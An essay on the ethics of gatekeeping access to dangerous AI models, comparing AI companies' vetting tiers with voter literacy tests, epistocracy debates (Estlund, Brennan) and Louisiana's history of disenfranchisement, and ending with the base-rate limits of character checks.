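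Admitting more people also affects voting and model access differently. As an electorate grows, each malicious voter's share of authority shrinks. But if a proportion p of a model's n users would misuse it, the expected number of misusers is pn, which rises as the gatekeeper admits more people from the same pool. Honest users can't outvote the misusers. They can help by finding and repairing flaws, but a repair has to reach every machine, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine. Treating everyone alike is therefore a much less natural starting point for exploits than for votes.

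### Expertise and authority

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, breaks the case for epistocracy into three premises:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that do not depend on how people reached them.
2. Some people know those standards better than others do.
3. Their knowledge justifies giving them political authority over the rest.

Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third. He argues that being right does not make someone the boss. His later essay *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) uses the example of doctors, whose right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent and not from medical knowledge. Most people have never consented to their government, so a wise ruler lacks even that basis.

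This objection doesn't apply to the approved user of an AI model, who claims no authority over anyone. It has more force against whoever controls access. Anthropic and OpenAI probably know more than anyone else about what their models can do, but that knowledge doesn't establish that they should decide who may use them. They do own the models, and they have the ordinary duty not to hand something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. A gun shop also owns what it sells and has the same duty, yet most countries don't let gun shops set the rules on gun sales.

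In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff accepts a limited role for expertise. An expert's authority can make up for the unreliability of the person who obeys, but only if obeying doesn't raise much the same problems it was meant to solve. Someone who can't judge a medicine may be equally unable to judge which doctor to trust. A refused applicant is in a similar position if the gatekeeper gives no reasons, because they have little evidence for deciding whether its judgement is better than their own.

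### Justifying a test to the people who fail it

Estlund rejects the third premise because he holds what Brennan calls the qualified acceptability requirement, that nobody may have authority or coercive power over others without a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. This does not require everyone's actual agreement, and the objections of someone who wants their own race to rule the others do not count. But a mistaken view can still qualify. Even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, Estlund argues, the state could not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. He gives no complete account of which views qualify, though much depends on which ones do.

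A problem with voter exams is that reasonable people can agree that some voters are incompetent and still disagree about which. Brennan gives the example of Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever and reasonable sister supports one of them. Sally would fail the exam, though it may be sensible for her to vote as her sister does. People can also disagree about what the exam should cover. If one candidate threatens civil liberties, a reasonable voter may think that economics hardly matters in that election.

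Anthropic's criteria for Red Team Access are open to the same disputes. A small firm without certified testers may object that it can rely on an experienced contractor to check the model's output, much as Sally relies on her sister. Another firm may ask why one recent credit for reporting a flaw should count for more than ten years of work under confidentiality agreements. These complaints don't show that the criteria are bad, but they come from reasonable people whom Anthropic might refuse.

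Estlund's requirement covers authority and coercion. A company that declines to sell a product exercises neither, and the applicant can go to a competitor. The requirement would clearly cover a law that made unlicensed use a crime. Between these cases, whether it applies depends on the applicant's alternatives. If only two or three companies have comparable models and all of them refuse the same people, the effect is close to a ban. Anthropic also examines applications for its highest tier with the US government, which makes a refusal there harder to describe as a private choice.

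Applying Estlund's argument to AI raises a further difficulty. Majority rule also subjects some people to others, so a critic might say that democracy fails the requirement too. Estlund replies that unequal suffrage also places some people formally and permanently under the rule of certain others. If nobody can justify this extra relation, people should do without it, which leaves equal suffrage.

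Applied to a dangerous capability, this reasoning could support either open access, which would remove the gatekeeper's power over applicants, or withholding the model from everyone, which would remove the user's power over third parties. A person who uses a popular browser has at least as good a reason to object to a stranger holding exploits for it as the stranger has to object to vetting. Both kinds of power need a justification under the requirement, but it doesn't settle which to give up if neither has one.

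### Brennan's lesser injustice

Brennan accepts the requirement but holds that universal suffrage is more unjust than a voter exam that violates it. He thinks a properly run exam would be about as unjust as a voting-age law, which also draws a line that reasonable people could dispute and excludes some seventeen-year-olds who would vote better than many adults. He considers this a small injustice. In his view, universal suffrage is about as unjust as a policy of enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries, which is a grave injustice.

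Both comparisons are doubtful. Everyone who lives long enough outgrows an age limit, but an exam could exclude the same adults all their lives. Brennan answers that almost anyone could pass with enough effort, but that answer is weaker for a person who has two jobs and no time to study. A jury decides the fate of one defendant, who never gets to sit on it, whereas most adults who live under an elected government can vote against it at the next election.

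Brennan's argument is more relevant to AI where it says that the injustice of an exam depends on how well it separates the competent from the incompetent, and on how good the evidence for this is. If the evidence were indisputable, he says, no reasonable person could object. A gatekeeper that could show that its criteria predict safe use would therefore have a much better answer to the people it refuses than one that merely finds its criteria sensible.

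The argument also assumes that the only choice is between two unjust systems. AI companies are seldom in that position. They can admit a doubtful applicant to a lower tier, approve a single project, watch the account more closely, or hold a model back until vendors have fixed the flaws it finds in their products. To justify a strict test, they would have to show that these alternatives, and not just open access, would be worse or would not work.

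Brennan acknowledges that nobody knows how well real exams would work and that they invite abuse, including what Gibbons, in *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, calls selection capture. He suggests that one American state, preferably one that isn't corrupt, try an exam before others adopt it. AI companies could run trials more easily because they already change their access tiers every few months, but they would need to record what the people they admitted went on to do.

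### Equal standing

Some philosophers object to epistocracy more for the relationships it would create than for the decisions it would make. Niko Kolodny, for example, defends democracy on the basis that citizens should not be one another's social superiors or inferiors. On this relational view of equality, even a benevolent upper class is objectionable. An official register of people fit to vote would create such a class and publicly mark everyone else's judgement as counting for less.

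*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI. If citizens came to defer to an AI system that supposedly knew best, they would lose part of the social basis of their self-respect, which depends on seeing themselves as sources of valid claims. Unequal knowledge need not have this effect. It becomes insulting when it is used to rank people, who, as Estlund points out, can deserve equal respect while differing widely in political wisdom.

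Ordinary licences show that a test can exclude people without degrading them. Many people fail a driving test, and their neighbours don't regard them as lesser citizens. The test covers one activity, people can retake it, and the licence gives drivers no vote on how non-drivers should live. A security certificate is much the same. If Anthropic refuses a firm access because its testers have no certificates, the firm's staff may be annoyed, but they have no good reason to feel degraded.

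How closely a refusal resembles disenfranchisement can depend on its grounds. A gatekeeper that doubts an applicant's honesty treats them as a suspect, perhaps because of an old conviction or a former colleague. One that refuses because of the applicant's country holds something against them that they did not choose and may be unable to change. Such refusals may sometimes be necessary, but they resemble disenfranchisement more than a failed exam does. The resemblance would be stronger if employers and clients came to treat access as a mark of trustworthiness and asked why someone lacked it.

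The political theorist Gwilym David Blunt addresses republicans, philosophers who think a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere with them at will, even if no interference occurs. He argues that epistocrats who respect people's equal personhood will have significant work to do to escape the charge of systemic domination. A small testing firm that has built its business on a restricted model could make a similar complaint about its dependence on the supplier. Even a courteous supplier can tighten the conditions or close the account, and the firm may have no way to contest it. Firms that pass every check could make the same complaint, so a fairer entrance test would not answer it.

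### Biases that come with competence

The demographic objection is that knowledgeable people won't necessarily make better decisions, even though knowledge improves decisions. Estlund imagines a society in which the people who seek education happen to be more racist than the rest. Schooling makes each of them a somewhat better judge, but giving them extra votes could still make policy worse. Even if one corrected the group for race, class and gender, a reasonable person might still suspect some bias that nobody had measured. Estlund thinks this suspicion, even if mistaken, is enough to make the scheme fail his requirement.

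Brennan's *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020) acknowledges the gaps that prompt the worry: white people, men, the rich and people in work tend to do better on surveys of basic political knowledge than black people, women, the poor and the unemployed. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* he answers two versions of the objection. The first is that unequal representation is unfair in itself. Brennan replies that a concern for fair procedure does not lead to equal universal suffrage, and Estlund agrees on this point, since tossing a coin would be fair too. The second is that an epistocracy would harm the disadvantaged. Brennan replies that some forms of epistocracy escape this problem, and that voters mostly do not vote in their own interest, so a richer electorate would not simply look after the rich.

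Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, reply that selfishness is only one of many ways in which the problem can arise. They compare it with statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who do not, because doctors prescribe them to patients at high risk. Something similar can happen with political knowledge. The difference between the people who pass an exam and those who fail it has two parts:

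difference in good decisions = effect of competence + difference that would exist without it

Suppose that knowledge makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to vote for the better option, but that the people who acquire it would otherwise have been 15 points less likely to do so than those who don't. They would still be 5 points less likely to choose the better option. The figures are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. Few people have a practical reason to study politics, so many of those who do are partisans looking for arguments to support their side, and partisans may misread the evidence.

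An exam can lower the quality of the vote even if the people who pass it have no vice. Ingham and Wiens describe a minority group that distrusts one party because of its racist past. If that party is the worse choice this year, the group will tend to vote correctly, even if poor schooling makes its members more likely to fail the exam. Excluding them would then make the result worse. Ingham and Wiens claim only that nobody has given a good reason to expect an exam to improve decisions, not that universal suffrage produces better ones.

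The objection does not rule out all reliance on experts, because it applies only where competence goes together with some other trait that makes decisions worse. Engineers choosing between two bridge designs may differ from the public in class and gender, but this hardly affects which bridge they think will stand. A stake in one of the bids could bias an engineer's choice, and the usual remedy is to make engineers declare such interests or to exclude those who have them.

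Much security work resembles the bridge, because whether a reported flaw is real does not depend on the tester's background or politics. But someone also has to decide whose systems to examine, and the interests of approved users affect that choice. A bank can meet the conditions for Red Team Access more easily than a rural clinic or a town's water utility. The money that helps the bank qualify also gives it valuable systems of its own to defend. Vetted defenders may then protect their own systems well and neglect everyone else's, without any ill will.

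How serious this is depends on the software. When a bank's testers find a flaw in a widely used browser and the vendor fixes it, the clinic benefits too. OpenAI's researchers, for example, reported the V8 flaws to Google. But nobody with access has any reason to look at the clinic's fifteen-year-old appointment system. OpenAI is interested in whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which may correct some of the imbalance if reviewers use it to favour people who protect neglected systems and not simply the applicants with the widest reach. The usual remedy for conflicts of interest doesn't suit this case, since it would be absurd to stop people from defending their own computers, but a gatekeeper could reserve places for people who defend other people's computers.

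Access differs from voting in one way that helps the gatekeeper, because the results of security work are easier to measure. Ingham and Wiens stress that nobody can measure who votes correctly without first settling which option was best, and that is what voters disagree about. A gatekeeper could record how many flaws its users reported, how quickly vendors repaired them and whose systems they were in. Those figures would show whether almost all the benefit went to large firms or whether that worry was exaggerated. They would not show what the refused applicants would have achieved, so a gatekeeper that wanted a fair comparison would have to admit some applicants who narrowly missed its criteria.

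Ingham and Wiens discuss the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra's enfranchisement lottery, in which the state would choose citizens at random and give the vote to those who completed a preparatory course. This avoids the bias as long as everyone chosen takes part. In Brennan's version they must also pass a test at the end, and the bias can return, because partisans or people from certain professions may pass more easily. Similarly, training people to use an AI model safely is less selective than testing them, but it would also admit people with criminal intentions who were willing to attend the course.

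### What a people achieves together

*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue, 2025) considers rule by an AI system that is more likely to decide correctly than any human or group of humans. Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to such a system, and uses this to isolate a fault he finds in every form of epistocracy, which is that it does not give a people, as distinct from the individuals in it, adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.

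A country that abolishes slavery after decades of public argument has achieved something together. If a wise machine had issued the same law on the first day, the citizens could not have claimed the reform as their own. But enslaved people would have been free much sooner, which matters more than anyone's moral record. This suggests a limit to the objection. Doing right together has value, but that is a poor reason to leave others in danger while a people learns.

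Donahue's argument concerns the relation between the public and the gatekeeper. It gives a refused applicant no complaint, because refusing one person an AI model does not take a decision away from the people as a whole. A people could decide well or badly how to share out a dangerous capability and how much risk to accept to help its defenders. If two companies settle these questions in their terms of service, the public has no part in the outcome, even if the terms are wise. A legislature that debated the matter would meet the objection whether it chose strict vetting or open access.

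### When access becomes a share of power

An amateur radio licence gives little power over others, and failing the exam for one is nothing like losing the vote. In the United States, candidates sit a multiple-choice exam based on a published pool of questions, and higher classes of licence open more frequencies. The government can refuse them permission to transmit, but they may listen without a licence and can retake the exam. A careless operator may drown out someone else's signal, but other people can usually trace the source, and the regulator, which answers to Congress and the courts, can take the licence away. An exam suits this kind of risk well because much of the harm it prevents is accidental.

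A model that finds flaws in widely used software gives its users considerably more power over others. Whoever finds a flaw first can report it, sell it or exploit it, and until a repair arrives, millions of people depend on that choice without knowing that anyone has made it. This power is limited, because it gives no right to be obeyed, it ends on each machine when the owner installs the repair, and another researcher may find the same flaw at any time. It is still enough to justify checking who gets the model, and it gives the people exposed a claim to some say in how the checking is done.

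A defender who is refused access has a separate claim. Consider a volunteer who maintains a small piece of code that thousands of companies have built into their products. Someone working alone can't ordinarily get the settings that OpenAI and Anthropic reserve for organisations. If the companies also refuse the volunteer the lower tiers, the person who knows the code best can't use those capabilities to protect it, while an attacker may have a stolen account or another company's model. A disenfranchised voter can hope that voters with similar interests will win the election, but there may be nobody else examining the volunteer's code.

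A gatekeeper that refuses such a volunteer therefore knowingly makes them rely on others for a defence they were ready to provide themselves. It seems to have a duty to reduce that loss, for instance by running the model on the volunteer's code and passing on what it finds. The duty holds even if the gatekeeper has good reason to distrust the volunteer, because that distrust doesn't justify leaving everyone who uses the code exposed.

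Suppose a model gives its users a lasting political or economic advantage. It might forecast markets, plan campaigns and draft legislation so much better than other models that approved firms pull ahead. None of these firms breaks a law or harms anyone in an obvious way. They spend their profits on more access and on lobbying, some of it over who should qualify next year. After a decade, people without access can neither compete with these firms nor avoid the effects of what they do.

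Access of this kind has become a share of power over others, because its holders can change other people's prospects and those people cannot escape the effects or obtain anything to offset them. How long an advantage lasts matters as much as how large it is. A flaw that somebody can exploit for a week may do more damage than a small commercial advantage, but the commercial advantage can grow until it becomes the permanent relation of rulers and ruled that Estlund objects to in unequal suffrage. Access to a model may turn into this kind of power gradually, with no sharp line, as its users come to depend on it and everyone else falls behind.

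Near that line, the arguments on both sides get stronger. The more a model lets its users do to other people, the more reason those people have to demand careful and honest users, as Brennan's competence principle would suggest, and to object to a small group holding the model. A better test can partly address both concerns for the flaw-finding model, because the main danger is that the wrong person gets access. It can't do so for the model that confers lasting advantage, because skilled and honest users would gain the same hold over everyone else, and a test that admitted only them would make that hold look respectable. The remedy would have to be wider access, limits on what users can do with the advantage, or public control of the model.

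Public control raises the question of which public should have it. Someone in Nairobi who uses a popular browser is exposed to what an approved tester in Texas does with a flaw in it, and to the effects of a refusal that keeps a Kenyan defender from finding the flaw first. They cannot vote for the US Congress, and they are not a customer the company has to please. Brennan argues that resident foreigners, who cannot vote, have a right not to suffer the decisions of incompetent voters. A comparable claim against reckless users or gatekeepers seems to extend to people in other countries who use the same software.

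Radio regulation partly solves this problem. Signals also cross borders, and governments agree on the use of frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency to which nearly every country belongs. A Kenyan who suffers interference from abroad has a government that takes part in those negotiations. No comparable body sets the terms of access to AI models, and the companies' programmes sometimes follow national lines, as with OpenAI's US-only launch of GPT-Rosalind. A US law that put the gatekeepers under the control of Congress would give a say to Americans but not to the browser user in Nairobi.

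## How voter literacy tests were abused

Brennan accepts that voter exams invite abuse, as happened in the American South. Between 1890 and the 1960s, seven of the eleven former Confederate states made voters pass some test of reading, writing or understanding. The tests did not mention race, because the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution had forbidden states since 1870 to deny anyone the vote on that basis. Officials still used them, along with other methods, to remove almost all Black voters.

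One such test, in Louisiana, is unusually well documented because the federal government sued the state over it in 1961. In *United States of America v. State of Louisiana*, the federal judge John Minor Wisdom (1963) reconstructed how the test had worked from convention journals, old newspapers, registration papers and the testimony of registrars, the officials who kept the voter rolls.

### From the grandfather clause to the understanding clause

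In 1888 Louisiana had slightly more registered Black voters than registered white voters. Ten years later a convention met to write a new constitution, and its president told the delegates that they had come to let white men vote and stop Black men from voting.

The new constitution let a man register if he could read and write, or if he owned property assessed at $300. He had to prove his literacy by filling in the application form without help, and the form asked for his age in years, months and days. Wisdom cites an estimate that at most a tenth of Black men of voting age would manage this. The same requirements threatened to exclude many white men, since about 40% of the state's registered voters were illiterate. The convention therefore added a grandfather clause, which exempted from these requirements any man who had the right to vote on or before 1 January 1867, along with his sons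 and grandsons. Black men in Louisiana gained the vote only after that date.

By March 1900 the number of Black registered voters had fallen from 130,344 to 5,320, and the number of white registered voters had fallen from 164,088 to 125,437. In the 1900 figures, 29,189 white voters and no Black voters had qualified through the grandfather clause.

In 1890 Mississippi invented the understanding clause, which required people registering to vote to interpret a passage of the constitution to an official's satisfaction. Delegates to Louisiana's 1898 constitutional convention rejected the idea, partly because they thought it fraudulent and partly because they feared giving registrars so much power. After the Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's grandfather clause in 1915, Louisiana replaced its own with an understanding clause in 1921. The committee that revived the idea met in secret and kept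 no minutes.

A delegation of Black leaders asked that committee for the vote. According to Wisdom, they did not oppose an objective educational requirement, but the clause Louisiana adopted had no fixed standard. Estlund doubts that any voter exam could be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. These leaders would have accepted one with a fixed standard, although they were in a weak bargaining position.

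For the next thirty years officials hardly used the understanding clause, because they had a simpler method. The Democratic Party let only white people vote in its primaries, which were the only elections that mattered. After the Supreme Court ended white primaries in 1944, Black registration rose from 1,029 to 161,410 in 1956. By then, having lost the simpler method, registrars in some parishes (Louisiana's counties) had begun to enforce the clause.

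### How the test excluded people

Worse schooling put Black Southerners at a disadvantage on any literacy test, and losing the vote made their schools worse still. Naidu's *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Postbellum US South* compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where voting laws differed. It found that disenfranchisement in the late nineteenth century reduced teachers per child in Black schools by 10–23%, with no significant change in white schools. Parents who could not vote had little influence over school budgets, so a test that excluded them also left their children less able to pass later tests.

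Most white voters never took Louisiana's interpretation test, because they had registered before anyone enforced it. The Citizens' Councils, private organisations that campaigned for segregation, set out to remove Black voters who had registered in the same years. In 1956 the council in Ouachita Parish challenged all 5,782 Black registered voters there, and all but 595 lost their registration. One ground was that they had not interpreted a section of the constitution, although the parish had not been using the test when they registered. White voters whose papers had the same defects stayed on the rolls. One registrar testified that council members corrected mistakes in their own applications while challenging Black voters for similar ones. Black voters who had been removed usually had to pass the test to register again.

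Louisiana registrars could decide whether to test an applicant at all and which passage of the state constitution to set. The constitution had 443 sections and filled 600 printed pages. Some registrars opened it at random, while others used cards supplied by a state committee for preserving segregation. White applicants often got passages they could answer with a stock phrase such as "freedom of speech", while Black applicants got provisions on subjects like sewerage bonds for New Orleans. A former registrar said that the committee's chairman, a state senator, had told her to use the hard cards on Black applicants.

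Neither the constitution nor any statute defined a reasonable interpretation. One registrar accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" from a white applicant. A Black applicant failed after correctly explaining that nobody may enter a home and take things without a warrant specifying what to search and seize. Another Black applicant recalled the registrar conceding that the answer was right, "but it wasn't like she wanted me to say it". In East Feliciana Parish, eight Black schoolteachers failed and eight illiterate white people passed.

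Registrars also helped the applicants they favoured. Many white applicants saw cards with sample answers, and one signed the sample card by mistake. In one parish, the wording of almost every answer changed whenever the registrar changed the model answer.

The state argued that a rejected applicant could go to court, but Judge Wisdom found no effective way to prevent or correct arbitrary decisions. Most registrars gave the test orally, so a judge had nothing to examine. Registrars who wanted to be fair had reason to fear for their jobs, because a board of the governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker could dismiss them at will.

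### What happened to registration

At the end of 1962, 8.6% of Black adults and 66.1% of white adults were registered to vote in the 21 parishes where the government had shown that registrars used the test. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of Louisiana*, an online summary of the case, mistakenly gives these figures as the shares of applicants whom registrars accepted. The difference matters because an acceptance rate leaves out people who don't apply. Red River Parish had 1,362 Black voters before its purge. Very few Black residents applied afterwards, and only 31 were registered at the end of 1962. Gatekeepers who tracked only their acceptance rate would miss everyone who had given up on applying.

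The court's figures for selected parishes show how much the results varied.

| Parish | Black voters, March 1956 | Black voters, December 1960 | White voters, March 1956 | White voters, December 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red River | 1,512 | 27 | 3,575 | 3,429 |
| Bienville | 587 | 25 | 5,328 | 5,175 |
| Ouachita | 5,782 | 729 | 24,184 | 24,789 |
| Rapides | 3,160 | 3,073 | 26,293 | 30,362 |
| All 21 parishes | 25,361 | 10,256 | 161,069 | 162,427 |

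Under the same clause, Red River Parish in Louisiana lost 98% of its Black voters and Rapides Parish lost 3%. The state's four largest parishes never used the test. The clause's wording can't explain these differences, so the results must have depended largely on what local registrars and Citizens' Councils chose to do.

Keele, Cubbison and White (2021), in *Suppressing Black Votes*, used rare records of Louisiana's voter registration rates by race from the end of Reconstruction to the present. They traced how the rates moved as the state changed its restrictions, then looked separately at the understanding clause. They found that Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points in the parishes that used the clause, with little effect on white registration.

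The court's table gives a smaller fall, from about 24% to 10% of Black adults, using the 1960 population for both years. But it pools parishes of very different sizes and doesn't account for what would have happened without the test. Black registration must have grown by more than 12,000 in the other parishes, because the statewide total fell by only 2,377 over roughly the same period. Neither figure isolates the test's effect, because purges often removed voters at the same time and the test then kept them from returning.

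### How much the tests mattered

Literacy tests were probably not the main cause of Black disenfranchisement across the South. *Disenfranchisement* (Jones, Troesken and Walsh, 2025) uses county voting records from 1876 to 1912 to compare turnout in ten Southern states before and after they changed their laws. It also checks whether turnout changed more in counties where Black men were a larger share of the electorate. Black turnout fell more during an early stage of violence, fraud and awkward ballot rules than after states adopted literacy tests and poll taxes (fees for voting).

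Some early ballot rules were hidden reading tests. Voters might have to put separate ballots into as many as eight boxes, and officials discarded all of a voter's ballots if one went into the wrong box. Jones and colleagues argue that these methods helped make later literacy tests possible. Politicians generally had to amend state constitutions to introduce literacy tests, and they could not have won enough votes to do so while Black men were still voting in large numbers. Once the earlier rules had reduced Black voting, the literacy tests made the exclusion permanent.

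Registration did not guarantee an honest election. Louisiana seems not to fit this account because it had 130,344 Black registered voters the year before the new constitution, but in 1896 many parishes reported more votes than they had registered voters.

*Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970* (Gray and Jenkins 2024) follows all fifty states as they adopted and dropped voting restrictions. In the South, poll taxes were associated with turnout about 18 percentage points lower, and literacy tests with turnout about 8 points lower. Elsewhere, where some states had adopted literacy tests to reduce voting by immigrants, the estimated difference was about 1 point and could easily have been zero. Most people there could read by the mid-twentieth century, and officials enforced the tests weakly. Naidu estimates that poll taxes and literacy tests each lowered turnout by 8–22%,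 which gives literacy tests a larger role relative to poll taxes than Gray and Jenkins found.

It is also unclear whom the tests excluded. Gray and Jenkins compared states and found that literacy tests did not reduce turnout more where the Black share of the population was larger. They suggest that the tests may mainly have excluded uneducated white people, because poll taxes and other laws had already removed most Black voters. But when they compared counties, almost all the effect was in those with large Black populations. States often adopted several restrictions at around the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

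Both patterns appear in Louisiana after 1898, when Black registration fell by 96% and white registration by 24%. The politicians who wanted the tests were willing to lose poor white voters as well. Louisiana abolished its poll tax in 1934, and by the 1950s Black voters were returning to the rolls, so the state now relied on the understanding clause for much of the disenfranchisement that other methods had achieved earlier.

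### From Lassiter to a national ban

In 1949 a federal court struck down an Alabama rule requiring voters to "understand and explain" the US Constitution, because it gave registrars arbitrary power, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision. In *Lassiter v. Northampton County Board of Elections* (1959), the Supreme Court upheld a North Carolina test of reading and writing. The justices held that a state might conclude that "only those who are literate should exercise the franchise", and nobody in the case had shown that officials used the test to discriminate. They distinguished the test from Alabama's rule, which was a device for racial exclusion because of its history and the wide discretion it gave registrars.

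The Louisiana judges applied that distinction in 1963, when they voted two to one to strike down the understanding clause, both because of its purpose and because it gave registrars power without standards. Judge West dissented because he thought that if registrars had misused a valid law, the court should forbid the misuse and leave the law in place. Judge Wisdom replied that fairer administration could not fix the clause, because judging whether someone "understands" a text is subjective even among people of good will.

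The judges also disagreed about the replacement test. Louisiana had introduced a multiple-choice citizenship test in 1962. Applicants drew one of ten cards and had to answer four of its six questions correctly. The majority did not rule on whether this test was constitutional, but barred it in the 21 parishes for people who had been eligible to register before it began. The ban would last until all voters there had registered afresh or the effects of the old test had gone. Without the ban, Black applicants would have faced a harder test than most white voters had ever taken. West objected that the court was suspending a law that nobody had found invalid. Justice Hugo Black called the interpretation test "not a test but a trap" when the Supreme Court unanimously affirmed the majority's decision in 1965.

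That case had taken more than three years and covered one state, and Congress was already looking for faster remedies. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 required officials to presume that anyone with six years of schooling was literate, which replaced a registrar's judgement with a school record. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 went further by suspending the tests in places that had a "test or device" in November 1964 and where fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered or voted (Medina, 2015, *The Missing and Misplaced History in Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder*). Nobody had to prove that a particular registrar had been unfair.

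The Act's broad definition of "test or device" covered any requirement that a voter "read, write, understand, or interpret any matter", show an educational achievement or knowledge of a subject, or "possess good moral character". It also covered requiring voters to prove their qualifications "by the voucher of registered voters or members of any other class". A security certificate, a clean background check or a client reference would each fall under this definition if a state required it of voters.

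South Carolina challenged the Act, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966). Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that suing one county at a time had failed, and that even if officials applied the tests fairly in future, unqualified white voters already on the rolls would keep their advantage. He called the good-morals requirement "an open invitation to abuse" because it was so vague. Vouching requirements were hard for Black applicants to meet where hardly any Black people were registered, because they could seldom find a registered voter willing to vouch for them.

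In *Gaston County v. United States* (1969), the Court refused to let a North Carolina county bring back its literacy test. The county had given Black children inferior, segregated schooling, so even an impartial test would have extended that injustice to voting. Congress extended the ban to the whole country in 1970, and all nine justices upheld the extension in *Oregon v. Mitchell*. Because they did not overrule *Lassiter*, a literacy test is still not unconstitutional in itself, but Congress may forbid such tests because of how officials had used them.

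### Purpose, content, administration and background

One of several faults in Louisiana's test was its purpose, which was to exclude people by race. In a 1956 manual that the state distributed to registrars, the Citizens' Councils wrote that the laws would "accomplish our purpose automatically" if officials applied them intelligently and fairly. Even a test with sensible questions can serve a bad purpose if the people who write it know who is likely to fail.

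The test questions were poor, whatever their purpose. Knowing how the state taxes railway carriages owned by non-residents has almost nothing to do with voting well. Literacy is more plausibly relevant, but Louisiana undermined that defence by letting illiterate people vote until 1960, and 37,365 of them were still on its rolls in November 1962.

Registrars administered the tests unfairly, giving different people different questions, marking and help. The citizenship test of 1962 could have removed much of this unfairness, since its questions had fixed answers. But even with an honest examiner and a good marking scheme, applicants would still have been on unequal terms, because Black applicants had attended worse schools and most white voters were already registered and would never have to take the test.

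### Features that made abuse easy

Anyone examining an entrance test, for voting or for anything else, can check whether it has these features:

1. Officials can choose who takes the test, or how hard a version each applicant gets.
2. Nobody has written down what counts as a pass.
3. The test demands knowledge or qualities that have little to do with using the permission well.
4. Some applicants can get model answers, informal help or a voucher from insiders, and others cannot.
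5. People who already have the permission keep it without meeting new requirements.
6. The gatekeeper keeps no records that would let an outsider compare its treatment of similar applicants.
7. A refused applicant has no realistic way to overturn the decision.
8. The people who control the test gain from refusals and can dismiss officials who admit too many applicants.
9. Applicants have had unequal chances to prepare, and being refused makes it harder to qualify later.

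The first seven do not depend on racism. Wisdom observed that a test without standards leaves room for "unthinking, purposeless discrimination" as well as deliberate discrimination. An OpenAI reviewer judging how much an applicant would strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem may unintentionally favour familiar kinds of firm. Because the criterion is vague, deliberate favouritism would also be hard to detect.

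The last two can also occur elsewhere, but in Louisiana they were powerful because of racial domination. An established security firm may profit when a rival is refused access, and a refused newcomer may find it harder to build a record. But that newcomer is not in the position of Black Louisianans, whose state ran their inferior schools, wrote the test and could dismiss the examiners. State officials also toured Louisiana urging registrars to work towards one racial goal, and decades of violence had taught Black citizens that trying to vote could be dangerous. An AI company usually earns money by admitting customers, and a refused applicant can sometimes go to a competitor. The near-total exclusion in Red River Parish is therefore a poor guide to how many people an AI access test would wrongly turn away.

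## What character checks can predict

A gatekeeper with honest motives has a harder task than Louisiana's registrars, who usually knew whom they wanted to refuse. The gatekeeper must predict which applicants would misuse a dangerous capability. Skill tests help little with this, as the security professionals in the BlackCat ransomware case showed. The usual alternative is a character check, which means judging from a person's past conduct, associations or references whether to trust them not to do harm.

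### What a check would have to measure

In vetting, character means a lasting disposition not to misuse a capability, even when misuse would benefit the person and probably go unnoticed. Someone who behaves well only under supervision may be safe to give access to while the supervision lasts, but a character check is supposed to identify people who don't need supervision.

Nobody can observe this disposition directly, so gatekeepers rely on indirect evidence. A criminal record leaves out crimes that were never detected or proved, and many of the offences it includes have nothing to do with hacking or pathogens. A declared purpose can change, even if the applicant was sincere. A good reputation is weak evidence because a careful fraudster works to maintain one. Employers can endorse applicants too, but often do so because they need those people to have access.

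It is also uncertain how far such a disposition exists. The legal scholar Deborah Rhode, in *Virtue and the Law* (2018), uses psychological research to question the law's assumption that people have a settled character that predicts their behaviour in any situation. Levin (2015), in *The Folly of Expecting Evil*, reports that some personality traits correlate with ethical behaviour, but that choices at work also depend on the organisation and the moral issue. A penetration tester who is honest at a well-run firm may behave worse after moving to a badly run one, and a check made when they applied can't take account of pressures that arise later.

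The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) met these difficulties when it considered who should handle dangerous pathogens. *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) lists the characteristics the board wanted. Three concern a person's record: no felony convictions, no terrorist ties and no history of professional misconduct. The others are emotional stability and sound judgement, a positive attitude to safety rules, and no vulnerability to coercion. The board found some of these very hard to measure objectively and doubted whether they would predict who was a threat. Vulnerability to coercion need not be a fault of character, since a decent person with relatives in a dictatorship may be easier to blackmail than a dishonest person who cares about nobody.

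### Nine attackers and five thousand harmless people

Even an accurate check would mostly flag harmless people if the base rate, the share of applicants who would misuse access, were very low. Suppose that 100,000 people apply and 10 of them are malicious. The gatekeeper's check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
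| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 94,990 | 99,990 |

About 1 flagged person in 556 is a threat, and one malicious applicant still gets in. If b is the base rate, s the share of malicious applicants the check catches and f the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, the general formula is:

chance that a flagged person is malicious = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

A flagged applicant is about 18 times as likely as the average applicant to be malicious, and the check lowers the proportion of attackers from 1 in 10,000 among all applicants to about 1 in 95,000 among those who pass. Still, only about 18 in 10,000 flagged applicants are malicious. For half of them to be malicious, the check would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless applicant in 11,000 while still catching nine attackers in ten.

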